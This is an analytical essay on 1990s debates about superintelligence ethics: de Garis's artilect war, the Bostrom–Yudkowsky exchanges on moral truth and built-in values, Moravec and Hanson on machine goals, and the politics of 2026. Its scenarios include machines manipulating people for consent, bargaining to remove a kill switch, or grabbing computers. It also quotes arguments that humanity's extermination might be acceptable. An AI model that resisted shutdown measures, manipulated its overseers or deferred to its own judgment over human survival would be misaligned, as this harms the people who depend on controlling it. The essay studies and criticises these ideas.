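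The manuscript answers letters from unnamed readers. To those who expected harmony, de Garis replied that they were asking humanity to trust artilects when so much was at stake, and that responsible leaders would plan for the worst. He called it "definitely plausible" that people would get used to artilects, which would then ignore them and leave the planet, but he didn't think Terran leaders would take the chance. To a reader who wanted a bomb inside every machine, he replied that a machine that knew about the bomb would see humans as a threat and try to get the bomb removed, perhaps by offering someone a cure for cancer in return. Another reader warned that his horror stories might provoke the public into stopping his research. He called this good advice and said he would "perhaps" tone things down.

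The objection that made de Garis think most was that artilects might improve so quickly once they became intelligent that nobody would have time to organise a war over them. He called the interval between the first signs of intelligence and explosive growth the "climbing time". He expected it to last decades because brains are so complicated, and thought the public would need only five or ten years to react. If the climbing time were much shorter, he conceded, there would be no artilect war, though humans might still have to fight the artilects and would certainly lose. His forecast therefore depends on progress that is fast enough to frighten people into fighting but leaves them time to form armies.

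### The politics of 2026

De Garis was right that the question would enter ordinary politics. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, November 2026). The bill, which pursues the Terrans' goal through legislation, has not passed.

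He also foresaw that some people building the machines would warn of the danger but keep building them. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Military rivalry is also an obstacle, as he expected. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, November 2026) reports that governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. The United States and Russia have both resisted making the rules binding.

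De Garis did not foresee how many positions people could take between building artilects and banning them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposes a general pause. De Garis's scheme has no place for someone who wants to build very powerful machines slowly and under inspection. AI companies also mostly promise benefits to people, such as better medicine, and seldom argue that a machine is worth more than humanity. Opponents can bargain over benefits and risks much more easily than over a religious duty to create gods.

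De Garis expected household robots to alarm the public, and in 2001 he doubted that machines would reach human intelligence within fifty years. Software that writes and reasons has alarmed people sooner than he expected. He forecast the war for the second half of this century, so nobody can yet say that it won't happen. But legislators are now considering the distinction he made in 1990 between intelligent machines that stay obedient and machines that redesign themselves. *Reason* reports that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

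## How did these writers differ from those who expected moral truth to guide superintelligence?

De Garis thought that human morals were merely a product of evolution, so a superintelligence would have no moral truth to discover. Yudkowsky thought there might well be such a truth, and that a superintelligence would find it and act on it. In December 1998, he and Bostrom disagreed on the Extropians list about whether a mind that knows what is good will do it, but neither assumed that moral truth must favour human survival.

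### What Yudkowsky believed in 1998

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the list about his new web pages and gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two years later, another subscriber asked why he sought the Singularity, and on 3 December Yudkowsky (1998) set out his reasoning in steps.

Yudkowsky's argument starts without assuming any goals. If no goal has real value, every action is worth exactly zero, so that possibility can't favour one action over another. If p is the probability that at least one goal has real value, and V(A) and V(B) are what two actions are worth in that case, the difference between their expected values is p × (V(A) − V(B)). The better action stays better however small p is, as long as it isn't zero, so you can act as if some goal has value. Nobody knows which goal that is, but Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence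 could work it out and would then do what is right, so building one is worthwhile whatever the answer turns out to be.

Yudkowsky assumed that moral questions have a single right answer, independent of anyone's opinion, and that nobody yet knows it. He called these assumptions "Externalism". In January 1999 he added that moral truth was probably as strange as quantum physics, since human instincts had no influence on it. But when Finney asked him whether moral truth existed, he replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know" and that he hoped it did.

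The step in which worthless outcomes cancel out works only for someone with no desires. If there is no objective value but you want your children to live, an action that kills them is still worse for you than one that doesn't. Fabulich (1999) made roughly this objection in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointing out that some goals might have value only to the person who holds them. Yudkowsky had already said that without an objective morality he could do whatever he wanted, and that he wanted to behave as if there were one. His position is consistent, but it gives people who would rather survive no reason to do the same.

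Yudkowsky drew a practical rule for AI builders from this, the "Prime Directive of AI": never let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the machine. The science fiction writer Damien Broderick objected that no limited mortal can know in advance which goals another mind would find arbitrary. Yudkowsky granted that the rule might be unachievable but said that people should try, and he put it more bluntly as "No damn coercions and no damn lies". By a coercion he meant a goal that the programmer imposes. When Michael Lorrey insisted that an AI must have at least one primary goal, Yudkowsky answered that the programmer didn't have to force it on the machine.

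### Do people already know some moral truths?

Bostrom replied on 4 December, disputing the assumption that nobody knows what the objective morality is. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could easily write down many such truths. He argued that if one of these truths is that people now alive should get the chance to survive, builders have to take it into account before they start. He felt pretty sure that waiting would be right if postponing the Singularity by a year would dramatically improve everyone's chances.

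Three hours later Yudkowsky denied knowing that torture is wrong. He was at least 90% sure that it was not right, and said he would still "cheerfully shoot" a torturer. But he thought the ultimate good might conceivably be intensity of experience, or that the torturer's pleasure might count and the victim's pain might not.

Bostrom's argument was stronger on this point because it doesn't require certainty. Someone who is 90% sure that torture is wrong should presumably also give substantial weight to the idea that it is wrong to let everybody die, which is enough to make a short delay worth considering. When Bostrom explained that he didn't use "know" to mean absolute certainty, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that they were "basically in agreement" and suggested that their arguments no longer conflicted. But they still did, because Bostrom's case for waiting a year works just as well with probabilities.

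Yudkowsky did better on the origins of morality. Bostrom had written that the human wish to survive may be an arbitrary result of evolution, but that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too and are no less real for it. He added that "good" is a word in a human language, so its meaning may well depend on human concerns. Yudkowsky rewrote the passage as if someone five hundred years ago were defending a flat Earth, although educated Europeans at that time knew the Earth was round. He was right that widespread agreement doesn't make a belief true. But people can correct a mistake about the Earth's shape by observation, and he didn't say what a superintelligence could observe to learn that torture is acceptable.

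He also thought the builders could let the machines decide whether people should survive. He argued that if it was right for living people to survive, the machines would follow the same reasoning and ensure it, and if it wasn't right, nobody should insist on it. He admitted that if the machines were not bound by morality "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it", an experiment that might leave nobody alive to learn from a bad result.

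Both men had a point about delay. Yudkowsky noted that 150,000 people die every day and feared that humanity would destroy itself if the Singularity took too long. That is about 55 million deaths a year, just under 1% of the roughly six billion people alive in 1998. Even if a superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it raised everyone's chance of surviving the Singularity by more than about one percentage point plus the risk of some other catastrophe during the extra year. A "dramatic" improvement would easily exceed that threshold, but Bostrom had only supposed that a year would bring one, and neither man tried to estimate what a year of preparation would achieve.

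### Knowing the good and being moved by it

In his next post, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted at length in his answer of 6 December, Bostrom wrote that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was prepared to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but whether it would act accordingly was "a different question" that depended on how much weight it gave to morality. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably tied to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

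Anyone who expects moral truth to make a superintelligence good has to believe that it will both find that truth and care about it. Intelligence plausibly helps with finding it, but it is much less clear that intelligence helps with caring. A swindler may understand that fraud is wrong, and a scholar can master a religion's dietary laws without following them.

Yudkowsky's label "Externalism" is confusing because philosophers use "internalism" for the view that judging something to be right necessarily gives you some motive to do it, and "externalism" for its denial. His Externalism placed moral truth outside people's opinions, but he needed something close to internalism about motives to expect the machine to behave well. He later changed his mind, and the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted him in a post as holding that "moral internalism is false".

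In 1998 Yudkowsky's main argument that a superintelligence would do what it knew to be right was that he didn't see anything else for it to do. This argument is better than it sounds, because wicked people have greed, fear or spite competing with their consciences, and a machine that began with no goals would have no such motives. Bostrom's evidence about clever villains therefore has little bearing on such a machine. But the machine wouldn't necessarily do good. With no desires at all, it might learn what is right and then do nothing.

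Yudkowsky avoided that outcome by asking programmers to make the AI "seek out *correct* answers" and base its choices on them, which amounts to giving it a motive. Bostrom wanted to give it one too. In practice, they disagreed about whether the builder should also tell the AI what is right, though in 1999 they went on to argue about whether a mind needs goals at all.

Billy Brown, another subscriber, gave a more careful reason to expect an AI to act on its moral beliefs. People choose their goals sometimes by logic, sometimes by emotion and sometimes on impulse, so they often break their own rules. Brown thought a sensible designer would give an AI one system for choosing among goals and enforcing limits on how it pursued them. He argued that an AI with this "unified will" would never knowingly violate its own ethics. Hanson had pointed out that many existing AI programs had conflicting goals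 and a separate module to settle the conflicts, and that such designs might eventually prevail.

Even if Brown was right about design, he had ruled out only weakness of will. His AI would act consistently on whatever moral system it believed in, but by "believing in" a system he meant, in part, adopting it. A machine might know the true morality as the scholar knows the dietary laws, and consistently follow something else.

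In January 1999 Yudkowsky tried to connect goodness and action by definition. He suggested that objective morality might be "the set of choices made by an SI" (superintelligence). In another post that week, he described it as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to people's goals and "motivates superintelligences". A superintelligence can't fail to be moral under these definitions, but they can't be used to predict what it will do. If it killed everyone, that would be the right choice. It is also unclear what would be moral if two superintelligences chose differently. Yudkowsky expected that they would all agree, or at least that they would all reject some options as wrong.

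### Would built-in values go wrong?

Yudkowsky called Bostrom's moral drives "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that if a superintelligence could recognise good and bad for itself, what it found might conflict with the values its builders had given it, and it might "try to remove the source of the conflict". He said he would prefer to be in the Magellanic Clouds, two neighbouring galaxies, when that happened.

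He also doubted that anyone could foresee what a machine would do if it highly valued human survival. He challenged Bostrom to define "human". If the definition were too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for unimaginable lengths of time while forbidding them to upload their minds into computers, or even to relieve their boredom. "I would prefer a quick death to creating our own hells," he wrote.

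This example rested on a general claim that errors in a machine's first design will either cancel out or grow. A machine looking for right answers may correct its builders' mistakes, but one with a mistaken goal has no reason to. Yudkowsky explained the following March that a small error can amplify itself "because you won't want to change it back". He gave imposed values a 1% chance of leading to "paradise" rather than extermination. He lowered this to one in ten thousand if people who made themselves more intelligent had to accept the same values. He didn't explain how he arrived at either estimate.

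In his reply of 7 December, Bostrom (1998) argued that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words such as "good", including how they intend to apply them in particular cases. The builders would have to choose a moral system that valued both human survival and people's gradual change into posthumans, then give the machine a strong desire to live by it. They could add safeguards, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic vote. If the builders still got it wrong, he wrote, "then possibly we're fucked."

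Yudkowsky was right about the difficulty. As his example shows, a definition of "human" that works today could be disastrous once people can change their bodies and minds. Bostrom's reply deals with vague words but leaves the harder problem of giving the machine the goals its builders meant rather than the ones they wrote, before it is intelligent enough to tell the two apart. Democratic votes would need a rule about who counts as a human descendant, and a superintelligence could probably persuade the voters to accept almost anything.

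These difficulties don't make Yudkowsky's alternative safer. A programmer still has to write the instruction to "seek correct answers," and if the programmer misunderstands what makes a moral answer correct, that error can grow too. His plan also fails if there is no moral truth. Bostrom's plan could still succeed in that case, since it requires only that the machine understand and care about the values people gave it.

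Earlier that day, Brown (1998) had asked why anyone should build a self-improving AI. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on one. He proposed instead a powerful tool that would lack full self-awareness and stop once it reached its single goal. It could write other programs but not alter itself while running. This would postpone the dispute, but Brown listed "writing better AIs" among the tool's uses, so its owners would soon face the same choice again. He hoped that by then they would have made themselves more intelligent.

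When John Clark objected to Bostrom's proposal on the grounds that nobody can outsmart someone vastly more intelligent, Bostrom answered on 8 December that the trick was to select values so that superintelligences "wouldn't *want* to hurt us". If nobody wants to commit crimes, he wrote, you don't need police. This avoids Vinge's argument about the prisoner in the house, which depends on the prisoner wanting to escape. Hanson suggested starting earlier, with machines too weak to be dangerous, and hoping that their more powerful descendants would inherit some of their morals.

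### Would it be wrong to protect humanity?

Bostrom had also said that, moral or not, people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to them. Yudkowsky replied that ensuring this would be immoral. He equated it with torturing children to death, and said he was much surer that it was evil.

This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Perhaps he had in mind something like bribing a judge, which is wrong whatever the correct verdict is. If a superintelligence is the only competent judge of right and wrong, fixing its verdict in humanity's favour would be corrupt. But the comparison assumes that the judge is honest when nobody bribes it, which Bostrom doubted.

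Bostrom answered that even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, people should do it "simply because we want to survive". He thought it was too much to ask them to engineer their own martyrdom. Most people would probably agree, but his answer covers only a slight wrong, since a strong wish to live wouldn't excuse something as bad as torturing children.

His argument from "moral insurance" is stronger because Yudkowsky could not dismiss it as selfish. He argued that a few humans who refused to upload might waste resources, but the universe has plenty. If human life turned out to have great moral value and people had let a selfish superintelligence destroy it, the result would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. Three days earlier, Yudkowsky had given a 40% probability that human awareness is a good thing. At those odds, keeping it is worth a tiny share of the universe,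 unless human awareness might be actively bad. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would make the same calculation and keep the humans without being told to. But it would do so only if it cared about the answer, so this part of the dispute also depends on whether knowing what is good moves a mind to act.

Yudkowsky later used a similar calculation himself. In March 1999 he imagined that killing off humanity might scare other intelligent species out of creating their own superintelligences. Even if only one species in a septillion (10<sup>24</sup>) could discover this, he thought it would be logical to devote an octillionth (10<sup>-27</sup>) of the available resources to keeping humans alive. In that case he would give up his own life to free his share, unless even his death might scare other species off.

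### The five writers compared

The table gives the views Bostrom and Yudkowsky expressed in December 1998 and those of the other three in their main writings on the subject. The last column shows whether each writer thought a future without humans could be acceptable.

| Writer | Is there a moral truth? | Would a superintelligence know it? | Would it act on it? | Must humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
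| Vinge | Silent, though he doubted that good and evil in their classical form would apply | Silent | Silent | He hoped they would, but gave no argument that they must |
| Moravec | Silent | Silent | Silent; he relied on built-in laws | No, if machines carry on their culture |
| De Garis | No, morals come from evolution | There is nothing to know | There is nothing to act on | Torn: Terrans say yes, Cosmists no |
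| Bostrom | Yes, and people know some of it | Probably | Only if it has moral drives | Yes, people should try to ensure it |
| Yudkowsky | Unsure, but people should act as if there is | Probably | Probably | No, unless moral truth requires it |

Vinge and Moravec doubted that intelligence guarantees kindness, but neither asked whether moral truth exists. Vinge asked the practical question of whether people could guide events "so that we may survive", and Moravec was more interested in how competition would affect the machines. De Garis did have a view about moral truth, and his doubt depended on it, so he would have to reconsider if someone proved that objective morality exists. Such a proof would not affect Bostrom's doubt, because he already accepted moral truths and still thought a superintelligence might ignore them.

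### Two reasons to accept the loss of humanity

Yudkowsky had once expected moral truth to save him. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 post, he recalled being sure that "the Powers will be ethical" ("Powers" was his word for superintelligences) and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. By then, he found this dream suspiciously close to what he wanted.

By December he still trusted the Powers' ethics but no longer thought humanity's survival was guaranteed. He put the chance that the Singularity is a good thing at 98%, and told a subscriber, Paul Hughes, that he would accept that exterminating humanity "may be the ethically correct thing to do". He compared it to the extermination of the Neanderthals, and couldn't decide whether he would have prevented that. In March 1999 he called humanity's treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip". But he thought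 this chance of a good result was about ten times the combined chance of all other happy outcomes, so by his reckoning the Singularity was also humanity's best hope.

He did not propose to kill anyone, and wrote that he would not use people "for spare atoms" under any conditions, though he predicted that a superintelligent version of himself might decide differently. His position follows from his idea of moral truth. If moral truth is as strange as quantum physics and does not derive from human instincts, there is no particular reason to expect it to include a place for humans.

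Moravec accepted the same loss for another reason. Yudkowsky (1999) sounded much like him when he wrote, in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors". But Moravec was content because he thought the machines would be humanity's children and carry on its culture, while Yudkowsky was prepared to defer to them because he thought they would be right. If the machines preserved everything human although moral truth condemned it, Moravec could be satisfied but Yudkowsky could not. The reverse would hold if they discarded every trace of humanity because moral truth required it.

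Hughes accepted neither reason. He objected that Yudkowsky's whole argument relied on objective degrees of ethical correctness. His counterexample was the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb other species to perfect themselves. They are far ahead of humans in technology, but Hughes would still resist them and try to become more intelligent on his own terms. The example doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he could reply that the Borg are not intelligent enough to have found the moral truth. But someone facing a real superintelligence would have no independent way to tell whether it had found the truth or was merely powerful.

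Bostrom also wanted people to create superintelligent successors. He thought it would be good as well for people now alive to become such beings, so their deaths would be a loss even if the machines were everything Yudkowsky hoped.

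## Did anyone before 2000 argue that intelligence does not decide a mind's goals?

Hanson made the argument most directly when he told the Extropians list in July 1998 that greater intelligence changes a creature's tactics but hardly changes its purposes. Five years earlier Moravec had described machines whose reasoning had no influence on their goals, but he offered this as a way to build robots and didn't argue that all minds must be like that. In early 1999 Bostrom and Yudkowsky debated whether a mind needs goals and whether it could have a reason to change its most basic ones.

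### Moravec's planners and what they want

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec suggested that automated companies might have minds with two kinds of parts. "Immensely powerful" modules for reasoning and simulation would plan what to do, while much simpler "conditioning modules" would define which outcomes were desirable. In very rational machines, a set of axioms could define these outcomes instead. He thought the choice of these simpler parts would shape the whole machine's character.

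Conditioning rewards actions that succeed, making them more likely in similar circumstances, and penalizes actions that fail, making them less likely. Moravec's third-generation robots rehearse a new task many times in simulation with the conditioning switched on, so they learn from the mistakes they make there. A better simulator would help such a robot learn faster, but the conditioning modules would still determine what counts as a mistake.

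Moravec's example for the planning was Shakey, a mobile robot that SRI built in the late 1960s. Shakey's program took a description of the current world and one of the world somebody wanted, and searched for a series of actions leading from the first to the second by treating the problem as a theorem to prove. Shakey's computer could handle only a few blocks, but Moravec expected factory supercomputers to be a billion times faster by 2025. He thought that such a program, given enough time, would find a solution of whatever "subtlety and deviousness" the task required, if one existed. The program has no way to reject the goal it is given, so more computing power only makes it better at achieving that goal.

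Moravec thought people could keep superior machines in their service because intelligence does not decide a mind's goals. He argued that enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination because humans inherit needs that conflict with the role, but a robot "can be constructed to enjoy the role". He cited the worker castes of social insects as a natural example.

Moravec expected the same construction to go wrong occasionally, when accident, human malice or unintended interactions produced a rogue "with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals". He used that phrase without comment, though it would seem close to a contradiction to someone who thinks great intelligence brings goodness. He didn't expect the rogue to reason its way to better goals, which is why he wanted the law-abiding companies to suppress it.

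Moravec's separation of goals from intelligence is less complete than it looks. A module that penalises cheating has to recognise cheating, and it relies on the clever part of the machine to describe what is going on. Suppose the module penalises taking property without the owner's consent, and the planner learns to get consent by manipulating people. The machine now behaves much worse, even though the module hasn't changed. Moravec saw some of this, since he expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of their built-in laws and wanted a period of tuning to preserve the intended spirit. So even if intelligence doesn't alter a goal, it can alter what the goal leads the machine to do.

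### Constitutions and reputation

Moravec needed a different account for the Exes, his machines in space, because they would redesign themselves with no human voters to maintain their laws. He suggested that an Ex would divide its mind into a detailed design, which it would change often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which it would hardly ever change. He reasoned that even a superintelligence could predict the future only poorly, especially when minds more complex than its own were involved. It couldn't calculate which basic principles would serve it best, so it would keep the ones that had worked and deliberately not question them.

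An Ex might still alter its constitution slightly by accident or after long study, or copy part of another's. Exes with effective constitutions would become more numerous and others would die out, so Moravec called constitutions both "the DNA and the moral code" of that world. Constitutions resemble de Garis's "givens", the top-level structures that a machine has no higher standard for judging, but de Garis expected machines to experiment on these structures, while Moravec expected machines mostly to leave them alone. In Moravec's account, an Ex uses its intelligence to redesign nearly everything about itself except its basic principles, which depend mainly on which Exes survive.

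His reason for expecting decency also concerns survival. A cheat would soon run out of partners among machines that can remember billions of others. If cheating brings ten times the profit of an honest deal but ends all further dealings, it is worthwhile only for someone who expects fewer than ten deals. Exes that live indefinitely would expect far more.

This is a good argument for honesty among traders, but it makes decency depend on circumstances. Moravec listed aggressiveness and fecundity alongside generosity as traits whose long-term effects no simulation could fully reveal. If aggression proved advantageous, the same process would spread it.

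### Can anyone predict what a superintelligence will want?

Dan Clemmensen, a subscriber to the Extropians list who jokingly called himself a "radical singulatarian", wrote on 8 July 1998 that a superintelligence's motives were "intrinsically unpredictable" and that there was no reason to expect it to be hostile, benevolent or indifferent (Clemmensen 1998). He hoped it would be benevolent and thought the possible benefit was worth the risk.

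When Hanson asked why nobody could assign probabilities, Clemmensen replied with a list of seven motives and an action for each. A mind that wants to become more intelligent quickly might turn the solar system into a computer. One that wants long-term power might send self-copying probes in all directions, and one that wants to die might destroy itself. Another might upload everybody by force to increase intellectual diversity, and another might decide that humanity is wonderful as it is and secretly prevent anyone from building a rival. Clemmensen saw no way to complete the list or to weigh its entries against each other. He also wondered whether the human idea of a motive would apply to such a mind.

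In reply, Hanson asked Clemmensen why he assumed "such a strong association between intelligence and motivations", a question Clemmensen quoted on 17 July. Hanson thought intelligence doesn't change a creature's main purposes "much at all", though it may change its tactics as it learns the consequences of different actions.

Clemmensen replied that human motives are much more complicated than an ant's, so a superintelligence's should be more complicated still. But ants and people differ in far more than intelligence, so the comparison is weak evidence. Hundreds of millions of years of separate evolution could explain why they want different things. A fairer test would compare people who differ in intelligence but are otherwise alike. Clever people seem to want much the same things as everyone else, which supports Hanson, but the range of human intelligence is tiny compared with the gap he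 was discussing.

On 20 July Hanson proposed to predict motives from selection and what he called legacy. Selection favours motives that help their owners survive and spread. Legacy covers the motives that descendants keep from their ancestors, translated to new circumstances.

Hanson applied them to two entries on Clemmensen's list. Selection doesn't favour a wish to die, because minds that act on it soon die. Legacy doesn't favour it either, because humans mostly want to live, though Hanson allowed for "certain translation possibilities". He didn't explain these, but a human wish to end suffering might become a wish to die in a mind that sees no other way to end it.

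Legacy and selection both favour a mind that wants power and sends out probes. Legacy favours it because humans and their ancestors have always spread into new places. For selection, suppose that only one of a hundred minds sends out probes, which carry copies of itself with the same motive. If its copies double ten times while the other minds stay put, there will be 1,024 of them against 99 others, or 91% of the total. The initially rare motive becomes dominant without any mind becoming more intelligent.

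Clemmensen objected that selection needs a population that replicates and mutates, whereas the only superintelligence that matters to people is the first one. He also thought this superintelligence would control its own motives and needn't keep any it had inherited. Hanson answered that such control wasn't new, because cultures have long been able to choose what values to teach their young, and selection has still had a big effect on which cultures exist today. He was also puzzled by the idea of a single grand mind with no replication or mutation in any of its parts.

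Clemmensen had the stronger argument for the period that worried him. Selection can be used to predict which motives will be common after many rounds of competition, but not what the first superintelligence will do in the short term, and a mind that destroys humanity and then itself would leave nothing for selection to work on. Hanson's answer about cultures concerns the long run, which may come too late for anyone now alive.

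That leaves legacy, Hanson's second factor, which depends on how the mind came about. In May, Clemmensen had written that a superintelligence would very likely start as one human working closely with a computer. Such a mind would begin with human motives, so legacy would apply to it, at least until it chose to separate from its human part, which Clemmensen thought it might do. A program written from scratch inherits only what its makers put in, intentionally or not.

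Hanson also accepted that intelligence could affect motives in two ways. Intelligent creatures can foresee which motives selection will favour, so those who want to be among the survivors can adopt them early. They may also try to bring their assorted inherited preferences under simpler principles, which could change their purposes much more than he suggested. For example, someone who values music, honesty and their children might reason that all three matter only for the pleasure they bring, and then prefer a drug that supplies more of it.

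Neither factor gives much reason to expect kindness, because humans would pass on both their pity and their cruelty, and selection for expansion favours minds that take what they need. But Hanson showed that someone can reject the expectation of benevolence without concluding that nothing can be known. He told Clemmensen and another subscriber that knowledge about the future improves gradually, with no point beyond which people know nothing.

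### A mind with no idea of people

Bryan Moss had started part of this discussion by complaining that people thought any intelligent machine could suddenly choose to "wreak havoc on the mortals". On 9 July Moss said that a benevolent or "useless" superintelligence was more likely than a hostile or useful one, because it would emerge from an environment fundamentally different from the human one.

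He gave his reasons a month later in *Who's Afraid of the SI?* (Moss 1998), which describes a superintelligence developing from a program that dealt with people through a personal computer. In its universe, voices, faces and gestures are the matter, and people's emotions are something like energy. It finds regularities among these as a physicist does, so to it people are "physical laws, not people". It might write epic poetry and invent products without ever learning that anyone was using them.

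In a follow-up post, Moss gave the example of an AI that trades on the stock market. The AI sees objects jumping about, looks for patterns and learns to predict the next jumps, while its owners see a profitable trader. Why the objects exist would be a religious question for the AI, which has no idea that there is a financial system to attack. Moss concluded that such a machine could be dangerous but was very unlikely to harm anyone intentionally, since it could be neither malicious nor benevolent towards people it had no concept of.

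Doug Bailey, another subscriber, doubted that a mind of human ability would stay so ignorant. He suggested that it could infer the stock market's importance from the computing power and security that people devote to it. He also imagined an AI whose ultimate goal was to process information as fast as possible, and so it took over computers that people needed. Moss replied that this was a virus, useful only as a weapon, and that an ordinary AI would have no motive to look for another reality because its own would be complete.

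In *Evolving AIs and the term "Virus"* (1998), Bailey pointed out that people have certainly harmed dolphins without understanding how dolphins view themselves. He added that an AI might meet a problem it couldn't solve in time with the computers it had, work out that more computers would be enough, and go and get them. It could do this without being hostile, and without its builders giving it a specific desire for computers.

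Moss's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a machine would be malicious, but a poor reason to think it would do no harm. He also reasoned that more courses of action leave people unharmed than harm them, but that is reassuring only if the machine picks at random. A machine trying to finish a large task will look for actions that help, and these may be among the minority that harm people. His picture of a sealed universe fits a stock-trading program well enough, but it doesn't fit systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which have to model people to predict what they write.

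### Does a mind need goals?

In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a superintelligence would act on moral truth. On 23 February 1999 they began another argument, under the subject line "Posthuman mind control", in which Yudkowsky denied that a mind needs to start with any goals.

Yudkowsky (1999) described a reasoning system that begins with a blank slate. By the argument he had used in December, the possibility that nothing has value cancels out, so the system can act as if some valuable goal G exists without knowing what G is. The system will also learn general rules about goals, such as that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. It can apply that rule to G, so its first aim is to think about G.

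Yudkowsky called aims of this sort "Interim" goals, because they follow from what the machine knows and change as it learns. He called goals that programmers impose at startup "Arbitrary". He thought builders had to protect Arbitrary goals with more and more special code, but could protect Interim goals by explaining the reasons for them. An AI told "make humans happy" would also know that its programmers had given it the instruction, and would form its own estimate of how much human happiness was worth, which would almost certainly differ a little from the one it had been given. He worried that a conflict between the two estimates might drive the machine insane.

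On 25 February, Bostrom (1999) pointed out a gap in the derivation. He wrote that a machine that knows nothing about objective values has no reason to look for them, since for all it knows the search might be horribly bad. For every possible goal that thinking would serve, there could be another that thinking would damage, and such a machine has no basis for favouring either. Yudkowsky had claimed two days earlier that joy is more likely to be good than pain is. That would provide a basis, but people probably believe it because they enjoy joy, and a machine with no desires would need some other reason to believe it.

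Even a machine meant to start with no goals would not be entirely without them. A program can calculate that one action has a higher expected value than another and then do nothing about it. A programmer has to connect the result to the machine's behaviour before the machine will act on it, and that connection partly functions as a goal. Yudkowsky's hope of protecting goals by explanation has the same problem, because a warning about catastrophe will restrain only a machine that already prefers to avoid one.

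Yudkowsky replied with five statements that he said held whether or not there is an objective morality. He said he could write an AI that operated without initial goals, and that simplicity was a reason to leave them out. He thought superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems at all, because goal systems were artefacts of human minds. He also argued that choices follow from knowledge and so "change with intelligence", though perhaps only by shifting priorities in the third decimal place.

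Bostrom answered that anything which behaves intelligently has goals by definition, because intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action. He distinguished goals from emotions with the example of a cold but shrewd military commander who feels nothing about the war but still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. Bostrom called an agent's ultimate goals its "fundamental values".

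The two positions are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky said that a mind needs no *initial* goals, and Bostrom said that a mind has goals whenever it acts intelligently. A machine could start with no goals and acquire some later, as Yudkowsky's was supposed to do by deriving an interest in G. Bostrom's definition also doesn't imply that the goals sit in a separate part of the mind where a programmer could find them. They might be spread through everything the mind has learned.

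### Would a mind change its own values?

Bostrom had started the argument by writing, as Yudkowsky quoted him, that a being with a fundamental value by definition "*doesn't want to change it*". People don't try to abolish their survival instinct just because they know that evolution produced it. Yudkowsky offered himself as a counterexample, saying he was trying to abolish his because an instinct that helped his ancestors reproduce was unlikely to match the right thing to do. But his example doesn't contradict Bostrom, because he wanted to give up the instinct in order to do what was right, so survival wasn't one of his fundamental values by Bostrom's definition.

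Billy Brown expected a superintelligence to improve its own goals sooner or later. Bostrom made his main argument by asking him, "Improve according to what standard?" He thought the machine would have no reason to change its values, because it could judge a change only by the values it already had. In 1990, de Garis had also noticed that there was no higher standard for judging values, but he had concluded that a machine's values might drift anywhere.

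Bostrom explained this with an imaginary robot, RatioBot, which exists on a computer screen and has two components. One is a long list of possible states of its world, each with a number for its value. The other simulates every sequence of actions up to ten moves ahead, and the robot performs the sequence that leads to the highest-valued state on the list. If it has four possible moves at each step, it must check about a million sequences. RatioBotII is slightly smarter, because a third component looks further ahead and sets subgoals.

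Suppose the list gives 5 to a state eight moves away and 9 to a state fifteen moves away. RatioBot will head for the 5 because it can't see the 9, while RatioBotII will adopt a subgoal on the way to the 9. Their lists are identical, though someone watching might think the two robots wanted different things. Bostrom counted the list as fundamental values and subgoals as non-fundamental ones, which is Hanson's distinction between purposes and tactics.

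RatioBot keeps its list partly because Bostrom gave it no component that could rewrite it. Its world is also small enough for the list to be complete, which no real mind's list could be. Yudkowsky objected that human minds don't work like this. He thought people have innate desires, which are fixed but easy to override, and purposes, which are propositions and, like any others, can turn out to be false. Bostrom agreed that RatioBot was not a model of a human. The example shows that a mind with stable values is possible, but not how many actual minds would resemble it.

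Bostrom allowed that fundamental values can change. He told Brown only that people don't change them deliberately and rationally, except in a special case he called a "mind-scan". He presumably meant a situation in which others can read a mind and will reward it for having different values. If so, the mind's reason for changing its values would still come from its old ones.

### The religious convert

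Yudkowsky answered that people switch fundamental values all the time, whenever they change religion. He said his own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to "serve humanity", then to "bring about a Singularity", and then to "do what is right".

Bostrom had three replies. A conversion might not be a rational choice, just as people don't rationally choose the new interests they develop at puberty. A religion might be a person's "official policy" rather than what motivates them, which would explain why so few believers are willing to suffer torment and death for it. Or the person might already have had conflicting values and settled on a weighted compromise, in which case none of the original values was fundamental. When Yudkowsky asked about a New Age believer who becomes an agnostic, Bostrom added that belief in the healing power of crystals is a mistaken factual opinion, not a value.

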